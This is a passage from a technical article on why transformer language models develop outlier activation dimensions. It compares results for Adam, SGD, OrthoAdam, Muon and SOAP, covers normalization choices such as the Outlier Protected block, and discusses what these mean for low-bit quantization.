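If the parameter space is rotated, SGD produces the original training run with the same rotation applied at every step. This property is called rotation equivariance. SGD with momentum also has it, because momentum only replaces the gradient with a running average of gradients. Adam lacks this property because squaring the entries of a rotated gradient gives a different result from rotating the squared entries.

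If neither the model's architecture nor its starting weights have preferred axes, SGD has no mechanism for aligning large values with a coordinate, but Adam might. This argument concerns only direction, since SGD could still produce a very long vector that isn't aligned with any axis.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why outliers line up with the axes. They worked at Anthropic and studied a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. On a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates in which at least one value exceeded 6.

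To avoid depending on such a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens:

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

For a stream without special axes, the kurtosis is close to 1 in the version used by He and colleagues, which first averages each coordinate over tokens, and 3 in the per-token version. The per-token value is 3 because the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3, and a sum of features in random directions looks the same. An average well above 3 therefore means that the axes are special, which the team calls having a privileged basis. An average of 3 does not rule out special axes, because normally distributed features would also give 3.

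The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 in most layers, but dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The team first tested LayerNorm, an obvious possible cause because it has per-coordinate gains and subtracts the mean. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector and so treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

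Elhage and colleagues also tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic causes outlier dimensions, and found evidence against this. Adding a large and a small number in 16 or 32 bits loses some of the small one's digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large values in coordinates of their own. If so, rotating a trained model, which mixes its coordinates, should raise its loss. When they rotated all the weights of the single-gain model, its loss changed by far less than it does between two random initializations.

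They then built fixed random rotations into two models before training. One model used the same rotation wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both trained as well as the baseline, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated activations that enter the feed-forward blocks, but with independent rotations the tails there were small.

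This result is expected if Adam is responsible. Adam keeps separate averages for each entry of the weight matrices, so it favours the axes of those matrices. After a shared rotation, the matrices still have common axes, although these no longer match the axes of the residual stream. Independent rotations remove the common axes, so the layers cannot all push activations along the same one.

Elhage and colleagues still called their conclusion provisional. They had reached it by ruling out other explanations and had not trained a model with another optimizer. A mechanism they had not considered could also have contributed.

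### Training with SGD instead

A 2024 study compared Adam and SGD with momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so poor training does not explain the difference. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a method for making models easier to quantize, relies on this kind of evidence when it describes outlier magnitudes as preventable artifacts of AdamW, the common variant of Adam.

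Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both the optimizer and the normalization in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of web text. All the runs below except the top one use softmax-1, a modified softmax that removes attention sinks. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient.

| Normalization | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
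|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, ordinary softmax | Adam | 26.9 | 264 | 1,104 |
| LayerNorm | Adam | 26.5 | 245 | 649 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | Adam | 26.6 | 230 | 629 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | Adam | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

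Changing to a single gain lowered kurtosis by about 40%, but kurtosis remained far above 3. Changing to SGD removed nearly all of the remaining excess.

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. Without momentum, SGD still ended with a much worse perplexity, so its low kurtosis could reflect a model that has learned less. The run with momentum is better evidence because it reached a perplexity of 25.3, compared with 26.6 for Adam in the shorter run. Kaul and colleagues also trained a 130-million-parameter model with Adam and softmax-1 for the longer schedule. That model reached a perplexity of 22.7, and its kurtosis was 175 at the first token and 144 elsewhere. Momentum SGD therefore has far smaller outliers than Adam, both at similar perplexity and at the same number of steps. No comparison matches both, because SGD learns more slowly.

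Momentum SGD's kurtosis of 5.0 is still somewhat above 3, a gap that the symmetry argument does not predict and the experiment does not explain.

### OrthoAdam and softmax-1

SGD is too slow for large language models, so Kaul and colleagues designed an optimizer that learns about as fast as Adam without favouring the model's axes. OrthoAdam does what the bottom row of the two-weight example does. It rotates the gradient, runs Adam in the rotated coordinates, and turns the resulting step back:

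$$\bar g_t=Q\,g_t,\qquad \bar s_t=\mathrm{Adam}(\bar g_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,Q^{\top}\bar s_t$$

Each weight tensor has its own random rotation *Q*, which stays fixed throughout training.

Softmax-1 addresses attention sinks by adding 1 to the denominator:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(s)_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights can now add up to less than one. If a head gives each of 100 tokens a score of −10, the weights add up to about 0.005, and the head contributes almost nothing. The extra 1 has the same effect as adding a token whose key and value are both zero. Sun's team had tried such a token in GPT-2, and the model still had massive activations.

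Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together in the longer 130-million-parameter runs. The attention column shows the share of cases in which a head attends most to the first token. The kurtosis and activation figures are averages over layers.

| Softmax | Optimizer | First token attended most | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens |
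|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 53% | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 2% | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 42% | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 2% | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-1 removed the attention sink and most of the difference between the first token's activations and those of other tokens, but left the outlier dimensions in place. OrthoAdam greatly reduced the outlier dimensions at other tokens, but left the sink and most of the spike in the first token's activations. Perplexity was between 22.7 and 23.1 in all four runs.

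In the LLaMA-style model that Kaul and colleagues trained, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at tokens after the first almost unchanged, at 169.5 compared with 170. Softmax-1 alone did not lower it either, but the two changes together reduced it to 6.9. At least in this model, the outlier dimensions persisted as long as either Adam or the ordinary softmax remained, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate remedies.

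The first-token spike that survives OrthoAdam is also a problem for the simplest version of the optimizer explanation. Kurtosis was 323 in a shorter run with a single gain, OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax. If nothing in the training procedure favoured an axis, the spike should have spread over many coordinates, so some other part of the setup must have distinguished the axes.

Kaul's runs suggest that normalization gains can produce outliers on their own when each coordinate has a separate gain. With softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 with a single gain, 381 with separate gains, and 188 with LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out LayerNorm as the cause because outliers persisted without its gains. Their experiment shows that outliers do not need the gains when Adam is present, but it leaves open whether gains can produce outliers on their own.

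In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together lowered first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and the largest first-token activation from 56,798 to 182. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. The first token's vector also became shorter, whereas a rotation of the stream would have lowered the kurtosis without changing the vector's length. When kurtosis is near 3, the largest entry is a fair guide to a vector's length. The largest entry at other tokens was 132, so the first token's vector was only about 1.4 times as long as the rest. Its largest entry of 182 would pass the cutoff of 100 for massive activations, but it is only about five times the median.

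### Small gradients and large weights

To find out how Adam produces outliers, Kaul and colleagues examined the weights that feed-forward blocks use to write to the residual stream. For each coordinate, they plotted the size of these weights next to the sum of their *v* values. Under Adam, coordinates with unusually large weights had unusually small *v* values. Because Adam divides by √*v*, the team concluded that the small values had caused disproportionately large steps. Under OrthoAdam, both quantities were much more even across coordinates.

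The plots show a correlation, and the influence could also run from the outlier to the small *v*. Take the earlier vector with one large entry $x_1$ and 767 entries of size 1. With RMSNorm and no gain, the normalized large entry responds to a change in the original one at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_1}\left(\sqrt d\,\frac{x_1}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)=\sqrt d\;\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2-x_1^2}{\lVert x\rVert^3}$$

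This is about 0.0008 when the entry is 300 and about 0.0000008 when it is 3,000. The large entry's effect on each other normalized entry also falls, by a factor of about 100. The stream reaches later blocks only through a normalization layer, so a coordinate that already dominates a token's vector receives very small gradients from that token.

Under SGD, the steps would shrink along with the gradients and the entry would almost stop growing, but under Adam, *m* and √*v* shrink together, so the steps can stay the same size. On this account, the outlier causes the small values of *v*, and Adam's division by √*v* lets the outlier keep growing. This would fit the small activations in the SGD runs, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

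### A trillion tokens without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, applied these ideas at a larger scale. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon writes the averaged gradient matrix as a product $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, in which *U* and *V* hold directions and Σ holds their strengths, and then sets all the strengths to 1:

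$$G=U\Sigma V^{\top}\ \longmapsto\ UV^{\top}$$

Rotating the gradient *G* by a rotation *R* rotates Muon's update in the same way, from $UV^{\top}$ to $RUV^{\top}$. Like Adam, Muon enlarges the weak parts of a gradient, but along directions that come from the gradient itself. Park and colleagues report that Muon runs at 97.9% of Adam's speed, while Shampoo, an older optimizer that also works on whole matrices, runs at 75.5%.

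Their recipe also uses an RMSNorm with a single learned gain. They kept this gain because a fixed scale either slowed early training or made later training unstable. They still trained the token embeddings with Adam to save time. To keep Adam's preferred axes out of the residual stream, they placed a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output matrix. Both matrices can be merged into their neighbours after training.

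To test the parts, the team trained LLaMA-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The accuracy columns show averages over ten benchmarks. For the 4-bit column, the team rounded weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Accuracy | Accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
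| Muon for embeddings too | 361 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single gain | 67 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, embedding matrices | 703 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single gain and embedding matrices | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Muon alone lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Adding the single gain lowered it by a further 96%, and only the full combination brought it close to zero. These results do not support blaming Adam alone. No run combined Adam with the single gain and the embedding matrices, so the results do not show how much Muon contributes once the other changes are in place. Kaul's run with Adam and a single gain had a kurtosis of 140, which suggests that Muon is still needed.

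Park and colleagues then trained one model with Adam and one with the full recipe, each on a trillion tokens. Excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout the full-recipe run. At 4 bits, the full-recipe model averaged 35.7 on the benchmarks and the Adam model averaged 26.5. Without quantization, the Adam model was slightly ahead, with 45.9 against 44.4. QuaRot, the method that rotates a finished model, removed most of the Adam model's disadvantage at 4 bits, with a perplexity of 16.6 against 14.4 for the full-recipe model.

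The two runs also used different learning rates, 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. These rates are not directly comparable because the optimizers scale their steps differently. But higher learning rates increase outliers in other experiments, so Adam's rate may explain part of the difference.

Attention sinks persisted in the model without outliers. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of sink heads had a few very large coordinates, and most tokens received strongly negative scores. In the model without outliers, the queries and keys had their magnitude spread over many coordinates, and the scores were more balanced. Both arrangements can produce a sink because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Kaul's combination of softmax-1 and Adam produced outliers but almost no sinks. Sinks and outliers can therefore occur separately, although the ordinary softmax clearly enlarges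 the first-token spike in models that have both.

### Outliers in other Muon-trained models

Later measurements mostly find smaller activations with Muon. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately with AdamW, Muon and their own optimizer, which fixes the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The largest attention activations were about 100 times as large with AdamW as with the other two. The root mean square of the feed-forward activations differed by a similar factor, so much of the gap may come from overall scale rather than a few extreme coordinates. With Muon, activations drifted mildly during training.

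Weights can still grow large under Muon. In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, Abouzeid (2026) measured the feed-forward weights in one layer of a billion-parameter model near the end of a 1,000-step run. Their overall size was 156 with Muon and 70 with AdamW, though only the AdamW run used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. These models replaced RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately. The replacement raised the loss by 0.31 under AdamW and by 0.97 under Muon, so the effect of a normalization layer can depend heavily on the optimizer.

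Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Beyond Outliers*, with six optimizers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters based on OLMo 2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and measured the max-to-median ratio just before the output matrix. Raising the learning rate increased this ratio under every optimizer. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, although Park and colleagues describe Muon as equivalent to a version of Shampoo that keeps no running statistics. Shampoo's result counts against the view that per-weight step sizes are the main cause, because Shampoo does not use them for weight matrices. However, the models kept per-coordinate gains, which could have favoured certain axes under any optimizer.

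A low ratio did not make these models easier to quantize. Vlassis and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models that had reached the same loss. Average accuracy after rounding to 4 bits was 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and 47.8% with Muon. They attribute the mismatch to the buildup of rounding errors across layers, which a single-layer measurement misses.

Switching to Muon after pretraining has little effect on outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned an existing model on eight tasks by adjusting a small part of each weight matrix. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two.

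## 2024: matched training runs that swap or remove normalization layers

The optimizer experiments left the role of normalization unsettled because Elhage et al. had swapped one kind of normalization layer for another but had never trained a model without any. In 2024, He et al. compared transformers that have no normalization on the residual stream with ordinary pre-norm models that learn equally fast, and then varied the optimizer in both.

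Their default was a pre-norm model trained with AdamW, and they repeated the main comparisons on several kinds of text.

| Training text | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot (computer code) | 130 million | about 0.3 billion in the standard runs |
| Languini Books | 100 million to 1.2 billion | 3.3 to 4.2 billion |
| BookCorpus and Wikipedia | 125 million | 12 billion |
| FineWeb-Edu (web pages) | 1.2 billion | 90 billion |
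| FineWeb-Edu (web pages) | 7 billion | 6 billion |

Their main measure is the version of kurtosis that averages each coordinate over tokens first.

### Exchanging one normalization layer for another

He and colleagues trained the 130-million-parameter model, which has 6 layers and a width of 768, in pre-norm form with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm without a gain. All three versions developed outliers, and their peak kurtosis was more than four orders of magnitude above its value at initialization. Kurtosis cannot exceed 768 at this width, so this comparison makes sense only for the amount above 1, which might rise from 0.01 to over 100.

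The model without gains had the highest kurtosis. This counts against Kovaleva and colleagues' explanation for BERT, that a few learned gains and biases grow large and produce the outliers. If a model's normalization layers have no gains or biases, its outliers must come from the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. Learned gains are therefore not necessary for outliers, though Kaul's runs suggest they can be sufficient.

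Post-norm did not prevent outliers either. In most layers, the post-norm model had smaller activations overall than the normalization-free model He et al. built later, but much higher kurtosis. Normalizing the residual stream limits the overall size of its entries but does not make them similar in size. Gu et al. could not have seen this unevenness by comparing vector lengths.

### Why subtracting the mean makes little difference

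LayerNorm and RMSNorm also differ in that LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and this step has a simple geometric meaning. Let **1** be the vector whose entries are all 1, and let θ be the angle between it and a token's vector *x*. Subtracting the mean μ from every entry removes the part of *x* that points along **1**:

$$x-\mu\mathbf 1=x-\frac{x\cdot\mathbf 1}{d}\,\mathbf 1,\qquad \mu=\frac{\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt d}$$

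If the angle is 90 degrees, the mean is zero and LayerNorm has nothing to subtract.

Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured this angle for a million tokens of Wikipedia text in seven models. Before normalization, it averaged 90 degrees with very little spread in four models with LayerNorm and two LLaMA models with RMSNorm, but not in GPT-2 XL.

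They also trained matched pairs of GPT-2-style models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, that differed only in the type of normalization. The angle to the all-ones direction stayed near 90 degrees throughout training in both versions. Angles to randomly chosen vectors looked the same, so training does not specifically avoid the all-ones direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

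A vector with a spike is still nearly orthogonal to the all-ones vector **1**. If one entry is 3,000 and the other 767 are small, the angle is about 88 degrees, because a single coordinate contributes little to the all-ones direction. Subtracting the mean therefore can't remove a spike and does little to create one, which is consistent with the similar outliers in He's LayerNorm and RMSNorm models.

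### The Outlier Protected block

The effect of removing normalization is harder to test because models without it usually train more slowly or fail, and a model that has learned less may have smaller outliers for that reason alone. A fair test needs a model without normalization that reaches the same loss as the normalized model in the same number of steps.

He and colleagues built one by replacing the useful effects of normalization with other mechanisms. They call the result the Outlier Protected (OP) block:

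$$\hat X=X+\beta\,\mathrm{Attention}(X),\qquad X_{\text{out}}=\hat X+\beta\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(\alpha\hat X)$$

The factor β is smaller than 1 and scales down what each block adds to the stream. Pre-norm has a similar effect, since the stream grows with depth while each block sees an input of fixed size, so later additions become relatively small. Without normalization, a block's output grows along with the stream. Suppose that each output has the same mean square as its input and is unrelated to it. Every addition then doubles the stream's mean square, which would multiply it by 2⁴⁸ over the 48 blocks of a 24-layer model. With β = 1/√48, the growth is only

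$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{48}\right)^{48}\approx 2.7$$

In practice, the team used 0.3 for the 6-layer model and a trainable factor that started at 0.1 for the 24-layer one.

The block also contains QK-norm, whose purpose here is to prevent entropy collapse, a training failure in which attention scores grow so large that each token attends to only one other token. Without a gain, normalized queries and keys of width $d_k$ have length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so

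$$\left|\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right|\le\sqrt{d_k}$$

For a head of width 64, every score lies between −8 and 8, so two scores can differ by at most 16. An attention sink is still possible, since the score gap in the earlier example was about 11.5.

The optional factor α keeps the inputs to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function at a typical size of 1. The 130-million-parameter models did not need it because they used ReLU as that function, and ReLU's output scales with its input.

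The table shows how well variants with 320 million parameters learned to predict text from Languini Books.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 0.001 | 16.2 |
| Pre-norm with QK-norm | 0.001 | 16.0 |
| No normalization, scaled branches | 0.0003 | 17.4 |
| No normalization, scaled branches | 0.001 | 16.6 |
| OP block | 0.001 | 16.2 |
| OP block, scores limited by a tanh function instead of QK-norm | 0.001 | 16.4 |

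The model without protection against entropy collapse reached 16.6 with a numerically safer version of softmax, but training failed with the plain version. The OP block matched ordinary pre-norm, here and at 1.2 billion parameters, where both reached 13.9. It did slightly worse than pre-norm with QK-norm.

### QK-norm is also a normalization layer

He and colleagues describe the OP block as unnormalized, but it includes QK-norm, a normalization layer that acts inside the attention heads instead of on the stream. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing normalization between the stream and the blocks, not of removing it everywhere.

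The team also changed the pre-norm block into the OP block in steps, training the 130-million-parameter model three times for each combination. A standard attention block has one normalization layer for its whole input. The team split this layer in two so that they could normalize the inputs to the queries and keys but not the values, or the reverse. The last column gives the highest kurtosis during training at the input to the second layer, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

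| Inputs with normalization | QK-norm | Scaled branches | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (standard pre-norm) | no | no | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| All | no | yes | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| All | yes | yes | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Queries, keys and values | yes | yes | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| Values only | yes | yes | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| Queries and keys only | yes | yes | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| Queries and keys only | no | yes | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
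| None (OP block) | yes | yes | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Most of the reduction in peak kurtosis came from scaling the branches and adding QK-norm, which lowered it from 131.8 to 12.7 with every pre-norm layer still in place. Removing those layers brought it to 4.3, a smaller gain that is hard to separate from the variation between runs. Without QK-norm, removing normalization from the values and the feed-forward block did not help on average.

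He et al. instead point out that the two combinations with the lowest kurtosis have no normalization on the values or the feed-forward input. If the stream doubles in size, the output of such a block also doubles, while the output of a pre-norm block stays the same, which they suggest encourages outliers. With a normalization layer on the values, kurtosis rose sharply in the first 10,000 steps and then fell, as it often did in standard pre-norm models. But the outputs of the model with a peak of 64.0 also grow with the stream, so that property alone does not prevent outliers.

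These runs cover one layer of a small model. The team did not report a larger model that keeps pre-norm and adds both QK-norm and scaled branches, so the contribution of the remaining normalization layers is less certain at larger scales.

### Results at 1.2 and 7 billion parameters

In the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on books, kurtosis in the second layer of the pre-norm version rose above 1,000. In the OP version, kurtosis rose slowly and peaked at around 20 in the worst layer. If a single coordinate accounts for a share *p* of the total squared activation and the rest is spread evenly, kurtosis is roughly *dp*². At this model's width of 2,048, a kurtosis of 1,000 corresponds to about 70% of the total in one coordinate.

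For the book-trained pre-norm models, the team measured kurtosis after the normalization layer. Massive activations at a few tokens hardly affect kurtosis there, so the high value must come from outlier dimensions. Measuring after normalization also makes the comparison with the OP model slightly uneven, because the layer's learned gains affect the pre-norm measurement and the OP model has no such layer.

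Scaling the branches of the pre-norm model, without adding QK-norm, lowered its peak kurtosis about tenfold and raised its perplexity by 0.2. Its kurtosis was still higher than that of the OP model.

A longer run on 90 billion tokens of web text gave a similar result. The OP model's loss stayed close to the pre-norm model's, and its kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout. In models with 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis across layers rose above 600 with pre-norm but stayed below 10 with OP. The OP model matched the pre-norm model's loss even though the team had tuned the training settings for pre-norm. However, the 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers normally use for a model of this size.

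The OP block was less robust in low-precision training. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, used 8-bit floating-point numbers for all the matrix multiplications inside the blocks, including attention. OP models diverged early because the learned gains in QK-norm exploded. Freezing those gains delayed divergence until the learning rate began to fall, about 42 billion tokens in, when large outliers built up in the last layers. Training succeeded once the team also normalized each block's output. Normalization in that position therefore helped to contain outliers, so He's results don't show that normalization layers always make them worse.

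### Kurtosis and the similarity between tokens

To explain why normalization matters, He and colleagues linked kurtosis to how much the vectors of different tokens resemble each other. The link starts from an exact identity. Let *X* be a table with *n* rows, one for each token, and *d* columns, one for each coordinate, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the inner products between tokens, and $X^{\top}X$ contains those between coordinates. A matrix product has the same trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) when its last factor moves to the front, so

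$$\mathrm{tr}\big(X^{\top}X\,X^{\top}X\big)=\mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\top}XX^{\top}\big)$$

$X^{\top}X$ and $XX^{\top}$ are both symmetric, and the trace of a symmetric matrix times itself is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The two matrices therefore have the same sum of squared entries.

The *j*-th diagonal entry of $X^{\top}X$ is $\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha,j}^2=n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the root mean square of coordinate *j*. Since the average squared entry is 1, the denominator of the kurtosis is also 1, and the squared diagonal entries add up to

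$$\sum_j (n s_j^2)^2=n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)$$

Separating them from the other entries gives

$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2$$

The identity is easier to read when all tokens have vectors of length √*d*, as they do after RMSNorm without a gain. Each inner product is then *d* times the cosine of an angle, and dividing by $n^2d$ gives

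$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+C=d\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\cos^2\theta_{\alpha\beta},\qquad C\ge 0$$

Here *C* collects the products between different coordinates. Kurtosis is at most the width times the average squared cosine between tokens. At a width of 2,048, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires an average squared cosine of at least 0.49, so extreme outlier dimensions can occur only when tokens are similar.

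Greater similarity does not imply higher kurtosis, because it can raise *C* instead. For example, every token could have the same vector of width 768, either concentrated in one coordinate or spread over all of them.

| Every token's vector | Kurtosis | *C* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7 in one coordinate, 0 elsewhere | 768 | 0 | 768 |
| 1 in every coordinate | 1 | 767 | 768 |

A rotation turns one case into the other without changing any angle between tokens, so the identity cannot explain why large values line up with coordinate axes.

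He and colleagues acknowledge that this step of their argument is not fully rigorous. They prove a version for normally distributed activations with independent coordinates. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the expected kurtosis of a wide layer is about 1 + 2ρ². This rises with similarity but never exceeds 3, far below the values in the hundreds that they measured.

The measurements followed the predicted pattern under Adam. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, the second layer had both the highest kurtosis and the most similar tokens, whose average correlation peaked above 0.8. Kurtosis and token similarity rose and fell at about the same time.

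A variant of the OP model provides more direct evidence. It restores only the final LayerNorm, just before the output matrix. Kurtosis and token similarity rose in the last few layers before that LayerNorm and hardly changed in earlier layers.

Attention is one possible source of the similarity. If all tokens attend only to the first token, a head adds the same vector to each of them. Attention sinks in trained models may contribute less similarity, because the first token's value vector can be very small.

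### Learning rate, epsilon and SOAP

He and colleagues then lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in the 130-million-parameter models, which reduced kurtosis without slowing training. In a 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, a peak rate of 0.0006 also produced smaller outliers than 0.001, again without slowing training.

To explain this, the team split the growth of kurtosis into parts. For one token, an update that changes an entry *x* by δ changes its fourth power, which appears in the numerator of the kurtosis, to

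$$(x+\delta)^4=x^4+4x^3\delta+6x^2\delta^2+4x\delta^3+\delta^4$$

The term $4x^3\delta$ can have either sign, so updates in opposite directions cancel. But $6x^2\delta^2$ is always positive and is larger for entries that are already large. Halving the learning rate halves δ and divides this term by four, so even with twice as many steps its total contribution is only half as large. In pre-norm models trained without momentum, the squared term drove the growth. But with Adam's usual momentum the linear term dominated, so this does not fully explain standard training.

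Another setting, ε, controls how strongly Adam enlarges steps for weights with small gradients. For a weight whose gradient stays at *g*, the step size is

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

If a weight's gradient *g* is 10⁻⁶, its step is 0.99η with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but only about 0.01η with an ε of 10⁻⁴. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 takes a step of about 0.99η either way. In the small pre-norm models, raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ steadily lowered kurtosis, and training slowed noticeably only at the top of that range.

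This fits the idea that outliers keep growing because Adam enlarges their shrinking gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, an ε of 10⁻⁵ kept kurtosis below 10 but made training much slower.

The team also tested an optimizer that does not favour the coordinate axes. *SOAP* (2024) introduced a method that runs Adam in rotated coordinates, like OrthoAdam, but takes the rotations from the gradients instead of choosing them at random. These rotations come from Shampoo, which keeps running averages of $GG^{\top}$ and $G^{\top}G$ for the gradient matrix *G*. Let $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ contain the eigenvectors of these averages, the directions that the averages only stretch. In the notation of *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025), one step is

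$$G'=Q_L^{\top}GQ_R,\qquad N'=\mathrm{Adam}(G'),\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,Q_LN'Q_R^{\top}$$

Adam still favours some axes, but these now differ from one weight matrix to the next and change during training.

He and colleagues compared four optimizers on the pre-norm model without gains: AdamW, its relative AdaFactor, and a version of each that runs in Shampoo's rotated coordinates. Rotation greatly reduced kurtosis for both, so the reduction does not depend on the details of either optimizer. The rotated versions also needed fewer steps to reach the same loss.

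Kurtosis and token similarity were no longer linked under the rotated optimizers, where tokens were more similar than under AdamW or AdaFactor but kurtosis was lower. In the identity, the similarity appeared in *C*, the products between different coordinates. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the same identity to explain why SOAP produces fewer outliers than Adam in image compression models. It proves that a diagonal optimizer is the worst case for the squared-update part of kurtosis growth, if third-order terms in the learning rate are ignored.

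### Changing both the block and the optimizer

The most complete comparison uses OPT-125m, a 12-layer architecture from Meta with 125 million parameters. He et al. started from the training settings of an earlier study and added their changes one after another. In the table, the 8-bit columns give perplexity after rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits. Kurtosis is measured at the end of training and averaged over layers.

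| Training settings | Pre-norm: kurtosis | Pre-norm: perplexity | Pre-norm: 8-bit | OP: kurtosis | OP: perplexity | OP: 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with AdamW | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
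| SOAP instead of AdamW, ε back to 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

In the pre-norm model, removing dropout (randomly switching off activations during training) improved perplexity but nearly doubled kurtosis. The higher learning rate again improved perplexity and raised kurtosis to 61.4. Raising ε lowered kurtosis to 43.6, and with SOAP it fell to 5.1.

SOAP's effect is larger than the drop from 25.6 to 5.1, because the changes in between had raised kurtosis. The matched run for SOAP, with the higher learning rate and the original ε, had a kurtosis of 61.4, so SOAP reduced kurtosis by a factor of 12.

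The OP model's kurtosis followed the same pattern at lower values. It rose from 3.6 to 7.1 and then 12.0, fell to 6.0 with the larger ε, and was 1.2 with SOAP, close to the minimum of 1. In the matched comparison, SOAP reduced kurtosis by a factor of 10, from 12.0 to 1.2. Rounding the SOAP model to 8 bits raised its perplexity by only 0.16.

He et al. conclude that the extreme outliers in large language models come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and diagonal optimizers. Their results support a role for both, because changing either the block or the optimizer lowers kurtosis and changing both lowers it further. But the results do not show that one cause depends on the other, since SOAP lowered kurtosis by a similar factor in both models, as it would if the two effects were independent and multiplied. The OP block also includes QK-norm and scaled branches, so its advantage cannot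 be attributed to removing pre-norm alone.

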